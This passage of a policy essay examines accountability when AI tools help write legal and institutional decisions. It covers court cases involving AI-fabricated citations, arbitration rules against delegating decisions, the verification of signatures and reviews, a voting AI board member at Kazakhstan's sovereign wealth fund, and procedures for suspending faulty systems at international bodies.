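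| Case | What the court needed to know | What supplied the answer | What stayed unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quebec | Whether the authorities existed and the award depended on them | Reference numbers, SOQUIJ and the award itself | What the arbitrator had asked an AI system, and when |
| Cornwall | Who had written the analysis | Copilot's leftover remarks and the expert's oral evidence | Whether other faults came from AI or from her notes |
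| Abbott | How the tool reached a diagnosis | The developer's published paper and oral evidence | Why any particular person tested positive |

The Quebec and Cornwall cases were discovered partly by luck. If the expert had deleted the stray remarks, or the arbitrator had cited real decisions, the AI use might have gone unnoticed. A log would have recorded it either way, but a log would not have helped in Abbott, where even the developer could not explain a result.

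### Who has to do the deciding

Sheehan's ruling fits a rule that arbitration bodies had already adopted. According to an article on Mondaq, a website that republishes lawyers' articles, the guidelines of five such bodies let arbitrators use AI for help with tasks such as research but not hand over the decision. In the strictest wording, the Silicon Valley Arbitration & Mediation Center says its arbitrators "shall not delegate any part of their personal mandate to any AI tool". The guidelines are not law, but courts can enforce the principle indirectly, because the New York Convention, a treaty on enforcing awards abroad, lets them refuse to enforce an award if the procedure was not the one the parties had agreed.

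The line between drafting and deciding is harder to draw. Russia tried to annul the awards in the Yukos case, arguing that the tribunal had delegated its powers to an assistant. The Hague Court of Appeal assumed that the assistant had contributed significantly to the drafting, but it upheld the awards because Russia had not shown that he took part in the decision.

Sheehan is stricter about drafting. The judge accepts research assistants, clerks and help with translation, but regards writing the reasons as part of deciding. Judges often discover that a first impression was wrong only when they try to justify it on paper, and they lose that chance if a model writes the justification. This is a good argument, and it applies more strongly to a model than to a human assistant, because a model can write a fluent case for a bad conclusion in seconds, while an assistant who struggles to write one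 may tell the judge.

According to another article on Mondaq, Canadian law limits the rule to decisions that involve discretion, so an official may delegate purely administrative tasks. In the submissions example, converting files and counting pages are administrative, but deciding that thirty differently worded positions amount to "broad support" takes judgement, as does a chair's finding that views are converging. To show that the judgement was their own, a chair could save a short, dated note of their provisional view before asking a model for a draft. The note would be better evidence than a statement made after a complaint.

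### What a signature shows

The Cornwall case shows why institutions shouldn't rely on a signature, as they usually do, to show that somebody exercised judgement. A signature makes somebody responsible for a document but doesn't show whether they read it. The rules for family cases require experts to verify their reports with a statement of truth, yet two of this expert's reports contained Copilot's remarks.

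Other signatories have failed in the same way. *Inteligența artificială a inventat legi și declarații folosite în instanță* reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 British court cases affected by improper use of AI in 2026. Those responsible included lawyers, prosecutors and police officers. One officer gave Copilot a transcript of a victim's account and asked for a text moving enough to make the judge cry. This count does not show how often reviewers miss errors, because judges seldom hear about errors that reviewers caught and nobody can count the errors that went unnoticed.

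A signature is more useful when it covers specific checks. Mondaq's *Upper Tribunal Observes That Uploading Confidential Documents Into Open-source AI Tools Waives* describes how an English immigration tribunal changed one of its forms after lawyers cited false authorities. The lawyer must now confirm that each authority exists, can be found from its citation, and supports the point. A lawyer who wrongly confirms this should expect a referral to the profession's regulator. The reviewer of a synthesis could similarly sign "I compared claims 1 to 60 with the passages cited and found two errors" instead of "I have reviewed this document".

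The log can then help to test whether the person who signed actually reviewed the document. If account 0231 opened the synthesis at 16:00 and approved it at 16:20, the reviewer had two seconds for each of the 600 claims. A longer gap is weaker evidence of a review, since the reviewer may have left the document open without reading it.

The secretariat can measure how well people review by planting errors in drafts, as it would to test an AI checker. If a colleague inserts 20 errors over several months and the reviewer catches 12, the estimated catch rate is 60 per cent. With so few errors, the true rate could be anywhere from about 36 to 81 per cent. Reviewers should know that these tests happen but not when, and the colleague must remove any planted errors that remain after review. The secretariat should repeat the test from time to time, because people who rarely find a mistake may start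 to trust the system too much.

The manager who decided that twenty minutes was enough for the review should also answer for the errors, since a poor result is not necessarily the reviewer's fault.

### An AI system with a vote

In October 2025, Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, announced in *First in the Region* (2025) that SKAI, an AI system, had joined its board with voting rights. SKAI uses a Kazakh language model and analyses board decisions going back to 2008. Marabai reports in *Your country's sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?* that SKAI can vote on strategic, financial and governance matters.

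*Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (Prime Minister of Kazakhstan, 2025) describes SKAI's first board meeting. SKAI reported that the fund's purchases from domestic producers had risen by 75 per cent in a year, to 721 billion tenge for the first nine months. The account does not include how SKAI voted or why. In the same months of 2024, the fund reportedly signed 414 contracts with 516 producers, which is possible only if some contracts covered several producers. If the figures are wrong, a reader cannot tell whether the error came from SKAI, the data or whoever wrote the account. The government also states that SKAI can generate substantiated recommendations and decisions on every agenda item. If so, the fund could publish these with the result of each vote, except where they contain business secrets.

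In *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*, Ospanov (2025) examines whether someone could challenge a decision that SKAI voted on. Kazakh company law allows only natural persons to be directors. Samruk-Kazyna told an association of minority shareholders that a special law lets the fund's sole shareholder elect the board. Ospanov points out that this law determines who elects the directors, not who is eligible, so the general rule arguably still applies.

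However, few people could take the question to court. A director who missed the meeting or voted against a decision may challenge it if the board broke the rules of procedure. A shareholder may challenge an unlawful decision that harms the shareholder or the company, but the fund's only shareholder is the government, which appointed SKAI. Outside investors are neither directors nor shareholders, so Ospanov suggests they ask for a written promise of compensation in case SKAI's participation invalidates a decision.

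SKAI has no legal personality, so it cannot be held liable for its votes. People upload its documents and configure how it takes part in meetings, and somebody might have to sign its ballot when the board votes by correspondence. Ospanov notes that this could count as delegation, and the law forbids directors to delegate. An auditor should therefore find out who chose the documents and wrote the instructions, because those people may have more influence over the vote than anyone on the board realises.

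A board that gives an AI system a vote can protect its decisions by counting the votes both with and without the system's. If the system is in the majority in a 5 to 2 vote, the result without it is 4 to 2 and the decision stands. If the system is in the majority in a 4 to 3 vote, the result without it is a tie, and the people on the board should discuss the matter again and decide it themselves. The board should also check that it has a quorum without the system.

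### When no court can review the decision

The care provider in Quebec asked a court to annul a decision, but immunity generally prevents a state from challenging an international body's decision that way in a national court. The UN's framework for a model policy on AI is optional, so a delegation cannot assume that a particular UN body has a procedure for complaints about AI, or that anyone there has authority to suspend a system. Member states need to write both into the body's rules before the first AI-assisted document appears.

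If reopening a paragraph requires consensus, a state that benefits from the error can block its correction. To prevent this, the rules could restore the square brackets around any passage that the inspectors find materially wrong. The passage would then no longer count as agreed, and states would need consensus to keep it rather than to reopen it. A delegation might complain about AI merely to delay the talks, so only a finding by the inspectors should have this effect, and only for the passages it covers.

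Brackets no longer help once states have adopted a text. States could agree in advance that if the inspectors find a material error in the basis for a passage, the passage lapses at the next conference unless states confirm it. Many would resist this, with some reason, because governments may already have passed laws or spent money based on the decision. A milder rule would require the secretariat to attach the inspectors' finding to the published decision, which would stay in force, so that anyone consulting it later would also see the correction.

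Suspending a system should take less evidence than changing a text. The inspectors could have the power to suspend a system for two weeks on reasonable suspicion, and for longer if they confirm a fault. During that time, staff should use the logs to find every other document written with the same version. The system should return to use only after somebody has explained the original failure and the system has passed the same test on new passages.

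The secretariat must also be able to work without the system. If summarising a submission takes one person an hour, 240 submissions would take six people a forty-hour week, not counting the time needed to merge the summaries. A secretariat that has cut those posts would find it very hard to suspend a faulty system a month before a conference.
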